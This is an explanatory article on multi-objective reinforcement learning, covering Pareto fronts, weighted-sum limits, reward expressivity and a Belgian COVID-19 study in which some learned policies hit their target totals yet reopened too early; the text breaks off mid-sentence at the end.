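# Learned control policies that meet a stated multi-objective preference but behave undesirably in execution

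## How multi-objective policies are trained, scored and chosen

Multi-objective reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act when several goals conflict. This training produces policies, which are rules that use the current situation to choose an action, such as how much water to release from a reservoir this week or whether to keep schools closed. Decision makers usually choose among policies by their scores, the totals each policy achieves on each goal. A policy can achieve exactly the totals someone asked for and still take actions along the way that they would reject. For instance, some simulated COVID-19 policies lifted restrictions before the epidemic was under control.

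### The decision process

In a toy example with made-up numbers, an epidemic planner sets limits on work, school and leisure contacts every week for twenty weeks. Tighter limits reduce hospital admissions but increase lost social contacts. These are the planner's two objectives, meaning quantities that it scores at every step and then sums over the twenty weeks. *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning* (Reymond, Hayes and colleagues, 2022) builds a full-scale version of this problem from a model of the Belgian epidemic.

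Reinforcement learning starts with a simulator and a policy that acts more or less at random. At each step, the learning program, called an agent, observes the situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that is higher when the step went well. Over many runs, it shifts the policy towards actions that lead to larger total rewards. The total matters because some effects come later. For example, closing schools means the loss of social contacts now but prevents hospital admissions some weeks later. One run from first step to last is an execution, and the step-by-step record of its situations and actions is a trajectory.

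The formal model is the Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next situation depends only on the present one and the action, not on the path that led there. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2022), in *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning*, define the multi-objective version by six ingredients, ⟨S, A, T, γ, μ, **R**⟩:

- S is the set of states. For the planner, a state records how many people are susceptible, infected, in hospital or recovered.
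- A is the set of actions, here the possible contact limits.
- T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The epidemic simulator supplies it.
- μ gives the probabilities of the starting states.
- γ is a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count.
- **R** is the reward function. It yields a list of numbers, one for each objective, where an ordinary decision process has a single number.

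A week with 300 admissions and 400,000 lost contacts gives the reward **r** = (−0.3, −0.4), counting admissions in thousands and contacts in millions. The minus signs turn costs into quantities of which more is better. Adding up the rewards over the horizon *h*, the number of steps in the simulation, gives the return of one execution, and averaging over executions of a policy π gives its expected return:

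$$\mathbf{G}=\sum_{t=0}^{h-1}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbf{r}_t,\qquad \mathbf{V}^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{G}\mid \pi,\mu\right].$$

With γ = 1, week twenty counts as much as week one, and a smaller γ gives later weeks less weight. Epidemics involve chance, so two executions of the same policy have different returns. Researchers normally report the average return, **V**, as the policy's score.

### Dominance, the Pareto front and the coverage set

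Suppose training has produced four policies with these average costs over the twenty weeks.

| Policy | Roughly what it does | Admissions (thousands) | Lost contacts (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | strict limits throughout | 2 | 10 |
| B | moderate limits | 7 | 6 |
| C | few limits | 10 | 2 |
| D | moderate limits, late | 8 | 7 |

B beats D on both counts. One policy Pareto-dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one:

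$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi'}\succ_P\mathbf{V}^{\pi}\iff \left(\forall i:\ V_i^{\pi'}\ge V_i^{\pi}\right)\ \text{and}\ \left(\exists j:\ V_j^{\pi'}>V_j^{\pi}\right).$$

No such relation holds among A, B and C, because each is better than the others on some objective. Choosing among them therefore requires a preference. If these four were the only possible policies, the returns of A, B and C would make up the Pareto front, which is the set of achievable returns that no policy can improve on one objective without doing worse on another.

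In a realistic simulator, nobody knows the Pareto front. An algorithm finds some policies, discards those that others in its collection dominate, and offers the rest as a coverage set. As Reymond and colleagues use the term, a coverage set is the Pareto front only if no policy, found or not, dominates any of its members. If training had missed B, D would have survived the comparison with A and C, and the planner would have seen it as a respectable compromise. Researchers often compare coverage sets by hypervolume, the volume of the region of returns that a set dominates, measured from a fixed reference point.

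### Three ways of stating a preference

The most common way to state a preference between objectives is to weight them. The planner puts a weight *w* on admissions and 1 − *w* on lost contacts, and the best policy is the one with the lowest weighted sum. This suits cases where each objective has a monetary value, or something close to one.

Weights are a special case of a utility function, a rule that turns a return with several totals into one number. Hayes and colleagues ask only that it rise whenever one objective improves and none gets worse. A planner who thinks that each further thousand admissions hurts more than the last, and feels the same about contacts, might use

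$$u=-(\text{admissions}^2+\text{contacts}^2).$$

This gives −104 for A, −85 for B, −104 for C and −113 for D, so the planner takes B.

Instead of using a formula, the planner can specify a desired return, meaning the totals that the policy should reach, such as 7,000 admissions and 6 million lost contacts. This requires a policy that takes the target as an input, and some neural network policies do.

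### Why a weighted sum misses part of the front

No weight selects B, although no other policy in the table dominates it. The weighted cost is 10 − 8*w* for A, 6 + *w* for B and 2 + 8*w* for C. C has the lowest cost when *w* is below ½, and A has the lowest when *w* is above ½. At ½, A and C tie at 6, while B's cost is 6.5.

On a plot of admissions against lost contacts, the weights set the slope of a line. Minimising the weighted cost means sliding that line out from the origin until it first touches a policy. B lies in a dent behind the segment that joins A and C, so the line always touches A or C first. A front with such a dent is non-convex, and weighted sums cannot find the policies in the dent.

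If the planner may toss a coin before week one and run A on heads and C on tails, the average is 6,000 admissions and 6 million contacts, which dominates B. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that when policies may randomise, the achievable averages form a convex polytope, a shape without dents. According to *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), mixing the policies that weighted sums can find is then enough to build an optimal policy for any preference that always favours improvement. But no single execution of the coin-toss policy has the average totals, because half end with about 2,000 admissions and half with about 10,000. Hayes and colleagues point out that patients would probably object to a random choice of medicines, and the public seems likely to object to a random choice of lockdown too.

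When policies do not randomise, a weighted sum of the objectives can miss many Pareto-optimal solutions. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested this on Deep Sea Treasure, a small benchmark in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the steps needed to reach it. Their version has ten Pareto-optimal solutions on a concave front. With eleven weight settings, the weighted sum ended up with only the two solutions at the ends of the front.

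They also tried a Chebyshev rule, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. In the planner's case, with an ideal point of (2, 2) and equal weights, the rule picks B because its larger shortfall is 5, compared with 8 for both A and C. On the benchmark, the Chebyshev rule found three solutions. Pareto Q-learning, which stores a set of undominated returns for each state and action instead of one number, found nine.

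A Chebyshev rule can in principle find solutions in non-convex parts of the front, yet it found only three, so geometry is evidently only part of the problem. Shah and Jeewa saw both the Chebyshev rule and the weighted sum find solutions during training and then lose them. On a larger task with three objectives, the weighted sum did better than Chebyshev, with a hypervolume of about 71 against 49, and Pareto Q-learning could not handle the number of states. In *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a smoothed Chebyshev rule does better than weighted sums on non-convex fronts but still has difficulty where the front is also disconnected. Linear weights nevertheless remain "by far the most popular" choice for multi-objective decision processes, according to the tutorial *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

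### From a plot of totals to a policy

The simplest way to build a coverage set is to train a separate policy for each setting of the weights. Pareto Q-learning and related methods learn many policies in one run. Either way, the planner gets a set of policies and usually chooses from it in what Hayes and colleagues call the decision support scenario. A plot shows each policy as a point, with admissions on one axis and lost contacts on the other. The planner picks a point and receives the corresponding policy. Nobody has to write down a utility function, because the planner expresses a preference by choosing.

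*Multi-Objective Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control* (2020) trained COVID-19 control policies under a range of weights and compared them with simpler threshold rules by cumulative epidemiological and economic costs, averaged over 100 simulated runs.

The alternative is to tune one reward by hand. An engineer decides how many lost contacts a hospital admission should count for, trains a policy, observes its behaviour, then adjusts the number and retrains until the behaviour is acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object to this on several grounds. One is that the search stops at the first acceptable policy, which may be far worse than one the engineer never tried. They cite work on a wet clutch, which has to engage both quickly and smoothly. One team got acceptable results from a single reward, but a later study that examined several utility functions found better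 policies.

Hand-tuning also leaves the engineer to make decisions that belong to the government. In a power system, doubling the reward for electricity does not necessarily double the output, so the engineer has to guess both the consequences and what the government wants. A single number also explains little when something goes wrong. If a robot with one merged objective breaks a vase, it can report only that swerving would have reduced value by 3.451 units. With separate objectives, it could report that swerving would have raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point, and the owner could then dispute the estimate or the priority.

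Some preferences cannot be expressed as a step-by-step reward. The planner's squared utility is an example, because the square of total admissions over twenty weeks is not the sum of the weekly squares. Also, when people change their minds, a policy trained for one fixed reward needs retraining, whereas someone with a coverage set can choose another policy from it.

These arguments are good, but practitioners have been slow to follow them. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) describes setting weights by trial and error as nearly universal among expert practitioners, even though retraining after a small change in the weights can produce a drastically different policy.

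### What the methods of 2025 and 2026 change

Much of the recent work keeps the same workflow but changes how the policies on the front are produced. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train one network that takes the weights as an input, so users can move along the front by changing the weights instead of loading another policy. On standard control benchmarks, this single network outperformed collections of as many as 200 separate networks. The method still uses weighted sums of the objectives. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) applies the same idea to lorries, with weights on safety, time and energy.

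Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, let the user of a simulated robot state the preference in numbers or in words, such as "run economically". The training data had no language descriptions, so the researchers generated them from the numerical weights with fixed templates.

Other work reduces the number of policies the decision maker has to review. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) object in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* that a front can hold a great many points and gives no guidance on how to weigh them. They treat each affected group's total as an objective and consider a family of fairness rules, from judging a policy by its worst-off group to taking the plain average. Their algorithm returns a short list that contains, for every rule in the family, a policy within a chosen factor of the best. For a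 public health programme, the list had three policies, with bar charts of the results by age and education.

In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, 2025), the user narrows the Pareto front step by step by setting soft and hard limits on the objectives. The case study used real plans for treating cervical cancer with internal radiation.

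Two other methods collect preferences by comparing behaviour. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025), a teacher compares pairs of short trajectory segments under given weights, and a model learns the rewards from the answers. In *MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a large language model compares the movements of simulated four-legged robots one criterion at a time, and the method merges the scores into a single reward. Both methods use these comparisons to build the reward, which does not amount to inspecting the finished policy before anyone runs it.

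An engineer tuning a policy by hand watched it act and rejected it if the behaviour was wrong. A planner who chooses from a plot can skip that step without noticing. Hayes and colleagues allow for a review before execution. In their example, traffic policies score well on total pollution, but a reviewer looking at a map finds the pollution concentrated around a school, so a new objective is needed. According to Mone and colleagues, though, decision makers typically see only a list of totals for each policy. They warn that a policy chosen this way may meet its numerical targets and still behave undesirably in practice.

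The planner who picks B can expect about 7,000 admissions and 6 million lost contacts. The admissions could be spread evenly over twenty weeks at 350 a week, or there could be none for fifteen weeks and then 1,400 a week for five. A hospital director would consider these different plans. What else about a policy is missing from its point on the plot, and how could the planner find out before the policy runs?

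## The Belgian COVID-19 policies that lifted restrictions too early

Reymond and colleagues posted the first version of their Belgian epidemic study as a preprint in April 2022. Some of the learned policies in it kept total hospital admissions low but began lifting restrictions while the virus was still spreading, and admissions were rising again when the simulation ended. The problem is visible in the number of infections, which was not one of these policies' objectives.

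### The simulator

Belgium went into lockdown on 14 March 2020 and began to leave it on 4 May. To advise the government on exit strategies, Belgian researchers had built an epidemic model and fitted it to hospital admissions and antibody surveys. Reymond and colleagues turned this model into a multi-objective decision process.

The model splits the population into ten age groups, from children under ten to people of 90 and over. Within each group, it tracks how many people are susceptible, exposed to the virus, infectious with or without symptoms, in hospital, in intensive care, recovered or dead. The speed of the epidemic depends on a contact matrix, a table of how often people in each age group meet people in every other group. Each week, the policy picks three numbers between 0 and 1 that scale contacts at work ($p_w$), at school ($p_s$) and in leisure ($p_l$):

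$$M=M_{\text{home}}+p_w M_{\text{work}}+p_s M_{\text{school}}+p_l M_{\text{leisure}}.$$

Here $M$ is the contact matrix in force that week. The work term includes transport, and the leisure term includes all remaining contacts outside the home. A value of 1 leaves contacts at their normal level, and 0 removes them. Contacts at home never change. The simulation represents the real lockdown as $p_w=0.2$, $p_s=0$ and $p_l=0.1$, so people keep a fifth of their work and transport contacts and a tenth of their leisure contacts. Because people take time to adjust to new rules, the model moves gradually from one contact matrix to the next.

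Each execution starts on 1 March 2020 with some initial infections. Lockdown begins two weeks later, and the policy takes over on 4 May. The execution ends seventeen weeks later, on 31 August, the last day of the school holidays. Schools stay closed in July and August regardless of the policy's actions. The simulator has a deterministic version, which follows differential equations, and a stochastic version, which draws the numbers of new infections, recoveries and deaths at random.

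Reymond and colleagues trained two groups of policies. Lost contacts were an objective for both. The other objective was hospital admissions (H) for one group and infections (I) for the other:

$$R_{H}=-\sum_{k=1}^{10}H^{\text{new}}_k(s),\qquad R_{I}=-\left(\sum_{k=1}^{10}S_k(s)-\sum_{k=1}^{10}S_k(s')\right).$$

Here $H^{\text{new}}_k$ is the number of new admissions in age group *k*, $S_k$ is the number of susceptible people in that group, and *s* and *s′* are the states before and after the week. An infection therefore counts in the week someone catches the virus, while an admission counts only when that person reaches hospital, about two weeks later according to the 2024 journal version.

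The lost-contacts objective compares the chosen contact matrix with the normal one and applies the difference to everyone who is susceptible or has recovered. It leaves out currently infected people, partly because their contacts spread the virus and so already affect the other objective.

The learning method, Pareto Conditioned Networks, trains a single neural network whose inputs are the state of the epidemic, the desired return and the number of weeks left. For comparison, the researchers also ran 100 fixed policies, ranging from no contacts to normal life. Each applies one level of restriction to work, school and leisure for the whole period.

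### How well the policies scored

The learned policies almost completely dominated the fixed ones. The difference was greatest among the compromises between health and freedom, where a learned policy could avoid more than 20,000 admissions for the same number of lost contacts. The table gives the preprint's scores, averaged over five training runs. All policies are scored on admissions and lost contacts, including those trained on infections. The last column is the average distance from the best front the researchers could assemble from all their runs.

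| Trained to reduce | Simulator | Hypervolume (higher is better) | Average gap to best known front (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Admissions | without chance | 0.679 | 0.010 |
| Admissions | with chance | 0.674 | 0.017 |
| Infections | without chance | 0.668 | 0.021 |
| Infections | with chance | 0.659 | 0.028 |
| Fixed policies | – | 0.600 | 0.058 |

A policy from the middle of the range flattened the curve of admissions and gradually gave people more freedom during the school holidays. The strictest policy held infections down but led to more than a thousand lost contacts per person over four months. Even this policy began to reopen workplaces and leisure at the end of July, when the epidemic had mostly faded out. According to the preprint, reopening too soon can start a new wave, and the network learned when restrictions "can be safely lifted".

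### Reopening before the epidemic was under control

That was not true of every policy. The evidence comes from the preprint's comparison of policies trained on admissions with policies trained on infections. In the spring of 2020 few people had immunity and there was no vaccine, so infections and admissions rose and fell together. As the table shows, policies trained on infections did only slightly worse on admissions than policies trained on admissions. The two groups also scored similarly on infections, but Reymond and colleagues report one exception.

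Some of the policies trained on admissions started to lift restrictions before the epidemic was "rooted out". Infections began to rise again, and admissions followed at the end of the summer holidays. Total admissions stayed low because the simulation ends there, but total infections were high because they had started rising earlier and grew exponentially.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1,000 people catch the virus in the fourth-last week of the simulation and that the number then doubles every week, for a total of 15,000 infections. If one infected person in fifty goes to hospital two weeks later, the wave will cause 300 admissions, but only the 60 from the first two weeks of infections will happen before the simulation ends. A policy trained on infections is therefore penalized for all 15,000 infections, while one trained on admissions is penalized for only a fifth of the admissions.

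Other policies from the same training had similar admissions and lost contacts but did not behave this way. Reymond and colleagues conclude that a policy can achieve a return that matches the decision maker's preferences and still behave undesirably in execution. They argue that decision makers should interpret such systems carefully.

These alternatives are the most important part of the finding because they show that a planner could have had much the same totals without the late wave. If early reopening had been the only way to reach those totals, the planner would have faced a real trade-off between freedom in August and illness in September. But the two kinds of policy sit close together on a plot of admissions against lost contacts, and nothing on the plot distinguishes them.

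A reviewer has to compare the restrictions with the state of the epidemic week by week to tell whether a policy reopened too early. The restrictions alone are not enough, because the strictest policy also reopened before the end of August, when it was safe to do so because few infections remained.

### Why the check on returns could not reveal it

In the preprint, Reymond and colleagues tested whether the policies achieved their target returns. They gave the network each return in the coverage set as the desired return, ran the resulting policy several times and compared the average result with the target. The policies came close to their targets in both versions of the simulator, and the researchers describe them as reliable on this basis.

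Comparing a policy's result with its target is a sensible test of whether the network can do what someone asks. It cannot detect early reopening, because the target and the result are both totals of the same two objectives over the same seventeen weeks. The targets are also the returns of runs that the program stored during training. Suppose one of those runs reopened the country in August and finished with 10,000 admissions and 800 lost contacts per person. A policy passes the test by matching those totals, and the obvious way to do that is to reopen in August.

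Hypervolume also depends only on the totals, so it doesn't reveal the flaw either. The group containing the flawed policies has the highest hypervolume in the table.

Scoring the finished policies on infections, a third quantity that the simulator had already been recording, exposed the problem without any new training. This worked here because infections give an earlier signal of the same harm, but someone had to choose to score the policies on them. A team that had worked only with admissions and lost contacts could have published the same coverage set and the same successful test without finding the problem.

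Training on infections from the start would have lowered hypervolume by only about 0.01 to 0.015. Reymond and colleagues describe the early reopening only in policies trained on admissions. But training on infections would not completely fix the problem, because the policy would still receive no penalty for infections after 31 August.

### How much the finding supports

The preprint refers to "a number of policies" that reopened too early, but neither it nor the supplement gives a count. The supplement plots an execution of every learned policy, about 140 in all, but the captions identify them only by number. According to the supplement, policies 60 to 140 all continue the lockdown at first and then relax it, differing in when they start and how fast they go. These policies fill the part of the front with fewer than 40,000 admissions. The ones that reopened too early also had low admissions,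 so they are probably in this group. The group is more than half of the collection, and its policies differ mainly in the timing of reopening, so if the early reopeners are in it, there could be three of them or thirty.

Reymond and colleagues also give no admission or infection figures for any individual flawed policy, and they do not define how close two returns must be to count as similar. They do not say whether the behaviour appeared in both versions of the simulator or in all five training runs. It is also unknown how large the late wave would have become, because no execution goes past 31 August.

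The researchers themselves judged the policies "undesired". Their team included epidemiologists and public health scientists, but they do not report showing the policies to any official responsible for approving such measures.

If two policies have nearly the same totals but only one ends in a growing wave of infections, a health minister is very unlikely to choose that one, so judging it undesirable seems reasonable.

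The evidence is a single observation about one simulator, reported in one paragraph. It is enough to prove that a policy can match a stated preference and still behave badly, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### The 2024 journal version

The study appeared in the journal *Expert Systems With Applications* in March 2024, with new experiments. Reymond and colleagues doubled the number of training runs to ten and, in most experiments, limited how often a policy could change the restrictions. The learned policies again beat nearly all the fixed ones.

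The new version also covers the strict end of the front in more detail. With no restrictions, admissions peak in mid-June and total about 150,000 by the end of August. Policies with 1,000 lost contacts per person reduce this total to 3,811 on average, or 2.59% of the unrestricted figure, by keeping one setting open, usually leisure, and closing the other two. Beyond that point, losing many more contacts reduces admissions only marginally.

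Neither the main text of the journal version nor a two-page workshop summary from the same year mentions the early reopening. The journal version still compares policies trained on admissions with policies trained on infections, but its main table scores both groups on admissions. The flaw had appeared when the researchers scored policies on infections.

The journal version also compares the restrictions themselves. At a similar social burden, policies trained on infections were 5.37% more permissive about work contacts and 16.41% more permissive about school contacts than policies trained on admissions, but 4.02% less permissive about leisure contacts. These figures are averages over all weeks and all trained policies, so they can show which settings the policies tend to keep open as a group, but not whether any one policy opened them too soon.

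None of this is evidence that the behaviour had gone away. The policies in the journal version come from new training runs under different rules, so they may or may not reopen too early, and the main text doesn't report a test for this. The journal version still calls for public health experts to interpret the results carefully, but it omits the example that had made the reason for the warning so clear. It also adds a practical argument for training on infections. Admissions lag by two weeks, so a policy that follows infections could react sooner to unexpected changes, provided that testing is widespread enough to measure them.

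### What later epidemic studies inspect

*Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL* (Chen and Zilka, 2025) is the closest successor. It uses the same multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) method with a new simulator calibrated on international COVID-19 data. Its policies set the strength of closures, vaccination and quarantine on a scale from 0 to 10. The three objectives are infections, deaths and economic cost.

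Chen and Zilka show behaviour as well as totals. Next to the Pareto fronts, they plot infections, deaths, quarantined people and interventions over a 50-day run for each of three priorities, so readers can see what each priority means in practice. Interventions stay below 3 when the priority is a balance between health and the economy, but when it is the economy alone, the policy does nothing and infections climb steeply.

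These plots show how different priorities lead to different policies, but they do not compare policies with similar returns, the comparison that mattered in Belgium. Infections are an objective, so a new wave that started well before day 50 would at least worsen the totals. When the priority is to stop infections, the policy starts with strong measures and eases them as cases fall. But no run continues past day 50 to test whether it eased them too soon. A longer run would need a different simulator because this one assumes permanent immunity, which Chen and Zilka consider valid only for short periods. They do not cite the Belgian study.

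Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues (2025), in *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19*, simulate a much longer period of 300 days. They fitted their model to intensive care data from England and compared the government's policy with two controllers, a rule that reacts when intensive care numbers cross a threshold and a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Both controllers substantially reduced the burden on intensive care across a range of assumed costs. If a policy reopens after four months, a simulation of this length also includes the consequences over the following six months.

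Two student projects build more directly on the Belgian work. Folarin's *Optimizing COVID-19 Control Measures Using Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, studies the Belgian problem and a French one. It aims to rank algorithms by their Pareto fronts, which means comparing totals. Vanspringel's *In mijn kot blijven?*, a Dutch-language summary of a thesis on fairness, weights lost contacts by each age group's risk of hospital admission, so that restrictions on young people count for more. The summary describes the epidemic curves of three learned policies. The strictest policy starts with a lockdown and gradually relaxes it, as many of the Belgian policies did, and keeps medical harm to a minimum. The curve for the middle policy flattens over the first 17 weeks, the same length of time as in the original study.

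*Empowering Epidemic Response* (Liu, Liu and Liu, 2026) reviews 19 papers on reinforcement learning for infectious disease control. The reviewers searched the medical database PubMed for work published between 2020 and July 2025. The Belgian study is not among the papers they cover. They group the papers by the problem they address, such as allocating scarce vaccines or balancing lives against livelihoods, and tabulate the interventions, objectives and algorithms.

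Liu and colleagues criticise some of these papers for scoring policies with plain weighted sums of health and economic costs, especially where researchers choose the weights or measure the costs badly. They also want standard benchmarks, since every team now builds its own simulator, which prevents direct comparison of results. Both proposals would improve the totals that decision makers see. The review does not discuss inspecting the trajectories behind those totals, or what a policy does in the last weeks of a simulation.

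## Why equal scores can hide different behaviour

Some of the Belgian policies reopened too early but had about the same totals as policies that did not. This can happen without a fault in the simulator or the learning algorithm, because a return is a sum, and very different sequences of weeks can add up to the same total.

### Two plans with one return

Suppose a planner sets a restriction level from 0 (none) to 4 (strictest) each week for six weeks and wants to keep both total restrictions and total hospital admissions low. The numbers are invented.

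| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan A, level | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Plan A, admissions | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 210 |
| Plan B, level | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Plan B, admissions | 60 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 60 | 210 |

Plans A and B have the same total restrictions and the same total admissions, so a plot of one total against the other shows them as the same point. Plan A eases restrictions gradually while admissions fall. Plan B lifts every restriction after week three, and by week six admissions are back at 60, having tripled in a week. A planner who looked at the weekly figures would probably reject plan B.

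Five levels over six weeks allow 15,625 sequences of restrictions but only 25 different totals, and 1,751 of the sequences add up to 12. Most of those would lead to different total admissions from plan A, so they would not tie with it on both objectives. But summing always loses information, because a trajectory with *m* objectives and *h* steps contains *m* × *h* scores and the return contains only *m*. Here, twelve weekly figures become two. The return stays the same whenever the changes in each objective add up to zero. For example, going from plan A to plan B changes weekly admissions by 0, −10, −20, −20, 0 and +50.

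Discounting breaks this tie, but on admissions it favours plan B, which ends badly. With γ = 0.9, plan A has about 178 discounted admissions and plan B about 168, because plan B's late wave counts for less. Plan B does worse on restrictions (10.8 against 10.0) because its restrictions come early.

### What a preference over totals cannot do

Let π₁ and π₂ be two policies with the same return, and suppose the decision maker would accept only π₁. Then every utility function gives both policies the same value:

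$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi_1}=\mathbf{V}^{\pi_2}\ \Rightarrow\ u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi_1})=u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi_2})\quad\text{for every } u.$$

Also, neither policy Pareto-dominates the other, and any third policy that dominates one of them dominates both.

A function has one output for each input, and *u* receives the same list of totals for both policies, so it gives them the same score. A weighted sum and the distance from a desired return are also functions of the totals, so the policies tie on those too. Neither policy dominates the other, because their lists are equal. Any third policy that dominates one also dominates the other, because dominance depends only on the lists.

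Computing a finer Pareto front does not distinguish π₁ from π₂ either, because it adds points elsewhere on the plot and the two policies still share one point. An algorithm that keeps only one policy per point could even discard π₁ as a duplicate.

Some planners apply the utility to each execution's totals and then average the results, instead of applying it to the average return **V**. In that case, two policies are certain to tie only if their totals have the same distribution, not just the same average.

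Exact ties are rare in a realistic simulator, so the version for nearly equal returns matters more in practice. A utility function has Lipschitz constant *L* if its value never changes by more than *L* times the distance between two returns:

$$\left|u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi_1})-u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi_2})\right|\le L\,\left\lVert\mathbf{V}^{\pi_1}-\mathbf{V}^{\pi_2}\right\rVert.$$

Take the planner's earlier utility, −(admissions² + contacts²), again in thousands of admissions and millions of lost contacts. For totals between 0 and 10, *L* is about 28.3. Policies with totals of (7, 6) and (7.1, 6) are 0.1 apart, so their utilities can differ by at most 2.83. The actual difference is 1.41, whereas the (7, 6) policy scores 19 points higher than a strict one with totals of (2, 10). The limit of 2.83 applies even if one of the two policies with similar totals ends in a new wave. The inequality also doesn't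 determine which of them scores higher, so the one with the wave could score slightly higher.

A planner can avoid this limit by using a utility with a jump, such as one that rejects every policy with more than 7,050 admissions. No finite *L* bounds the change in utility at a jump, so this rule can separate policies with very similar returns. But it still separates them by their totals. If the policy with the late wave has 7,000 admissions and the sound policy has 7,100, the rule rejects the sound one.

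### Scoring each week before adding up

The proof covers only preferences applied to the totals. A planner can instead transform each week's score before adding. Squaring weekly admissions gives 9,100 for plan A and 9,700 for plan B, which correctly breaks the tie in favour of plan A. However, a third plan with plan B's admissions in falling order (60, 60, 40, 20, 20, 10) also gets 9,700, because squaring penalises weeks with high admissions regardless of when they occur.

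*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when harm depends on both short-term and long-term totals. In its example, an employer assigns three workers of different skill to three jobs with toxic substances for 30 days. Each worker's daily dose depends on the job's toxicity, the worker's skill and some random variation. Harm rises steeply around 25 units a day and around 400 units a month.

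A policy trained on monthly totals rotated the workers and kept each worker's total near 400, but it exceeded the daily limit on some days. For example, the most toxic job gives the worker of middling skill about 28 units a day. A policy trained on daily doses mostly left workers in the jobs that suited their skills, and nothing limited their monthly totals.

Mertens and colleagues argue that no standard training criterion handles several timescales at once. When they multiplied the daily, monthly and long-run utilities together, the resulting policy mostly gave the most toxic job to the least experienced worker, at an average of about 56 units a day. They conclude that the employer needs more staff or better protection, which the policies trained on one timescale would not have made clear. The example is small and artificial, but it shows that adding the missing timescale to the score can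 produce new behaviour that somebody still has to inspect.

### What a single reward can express

Choosing a better reward cannot always make exactly the acceptable policies score best. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* for Markov rewards and policies that always choose the same action in the same situation. Markov rewards depend only on the current situation and action (and possibly the next situation). One way they define a task is to list the acceptable policies. A reward expresses the task if all the acceptable policies are optimal and all others score lower.

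Their simplest interesting counterexample has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that choose a different action in each state. In an epidemic version, the states are odd and even weeks, and the actions are tight and loose limits. The planner wants the limits to alternate, in either order. "Tight then loose" and "loose then tight" are therefore acceptable, while "always tight" and "always loose" are not.

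The weeks alternate regardless of the policy, so a policy's score is one number for its odd-week choice plus another for its even-week choice. The scores of the two alternating policies therefore add up to the same total as the scores of the two constant policies. If both alternating policies have the highest possible score *M*, the constant policies' scores add up to 2*M*. Neither can exceed *M*, so both equal *M*, and all four policies are optimal.

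A similar failure affects the instruction "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Abel and colleagues also found such failures when they sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

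An efficient algorithm can take a set of acceptable policies and find a suitable reward, or report that none exists. In one test, an agent had to reach a goal on a grid with a fire, and its moves sometimes slipped sideways. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. With the algorithm's reward, the agent learned an acceptable policy. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned policies that did not quite match either of them. But the algorithm needs a model of the environment, and it cannot discover which policies are acceptable because it needs those as input too.

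Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require a reward to rank all policies as the decision maker would, not just identify the best one, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a preference over several objectives only if that preference amounts to a weighted sum of them.

A planner might judge policies by the worse of two totals. Which objective to improve this week then depends on which has fallen behind. A single Markov reward cannot represent this preference in general, because it always has an optimal policy that does not depend on the past. Outside trivial cases, it also cannot represent the rule "keep admissions below a limit, then minimise lost contacts".

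This is a good reason to keep objectives separate, but doing so does not distinguish plans A and B. The worse-of-two rule and the limit rule both use only the totals, so the plans tie under them too.

Skalse and Abate also consider instructions about what a policy could do rather than what it does, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". An epidemic planner might similarly require that a new lockdown could always keep admissions within hospital capacity. For a known simulator, an engineer can work out which situations meet this requirement and write a suitable reward. But Skalse and Abate show that no single reward works in every environment unless the instruction makes no real difference. If a more contagious variant appears, some situations that used to be safe no longer are, and the old reward would be wrong.

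### What several rewards can express

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives the planner several rewards and a minimum total for each. A policy is feasible if it reaches every minimum. The rewards and minimums express the task if every acceptable policy is feasible and no unacceptable policy is.

No single reward can express the alternating-weeks task in Abel and colleagues' sense, but two rewards of this kind can. In Miura's numbers, a loose week scores (1, −1), a tight week scores (0, 0), the minimums are (2, −8) and the discount factor is 0.9. Over an unlimited number of weeks, the first total is 10 for "always loose", 5.26 for "loose then tight", 4.74 for "tight then loose" and 0 for "always tight". The second total is the negative of the first, so meeting both minimums requires a first total between 2 and 8. Of these four policies, only the two that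 alternate meet that requirement.

The general result depends on how often a policy visits each combination of state and action, with later visits discounted:

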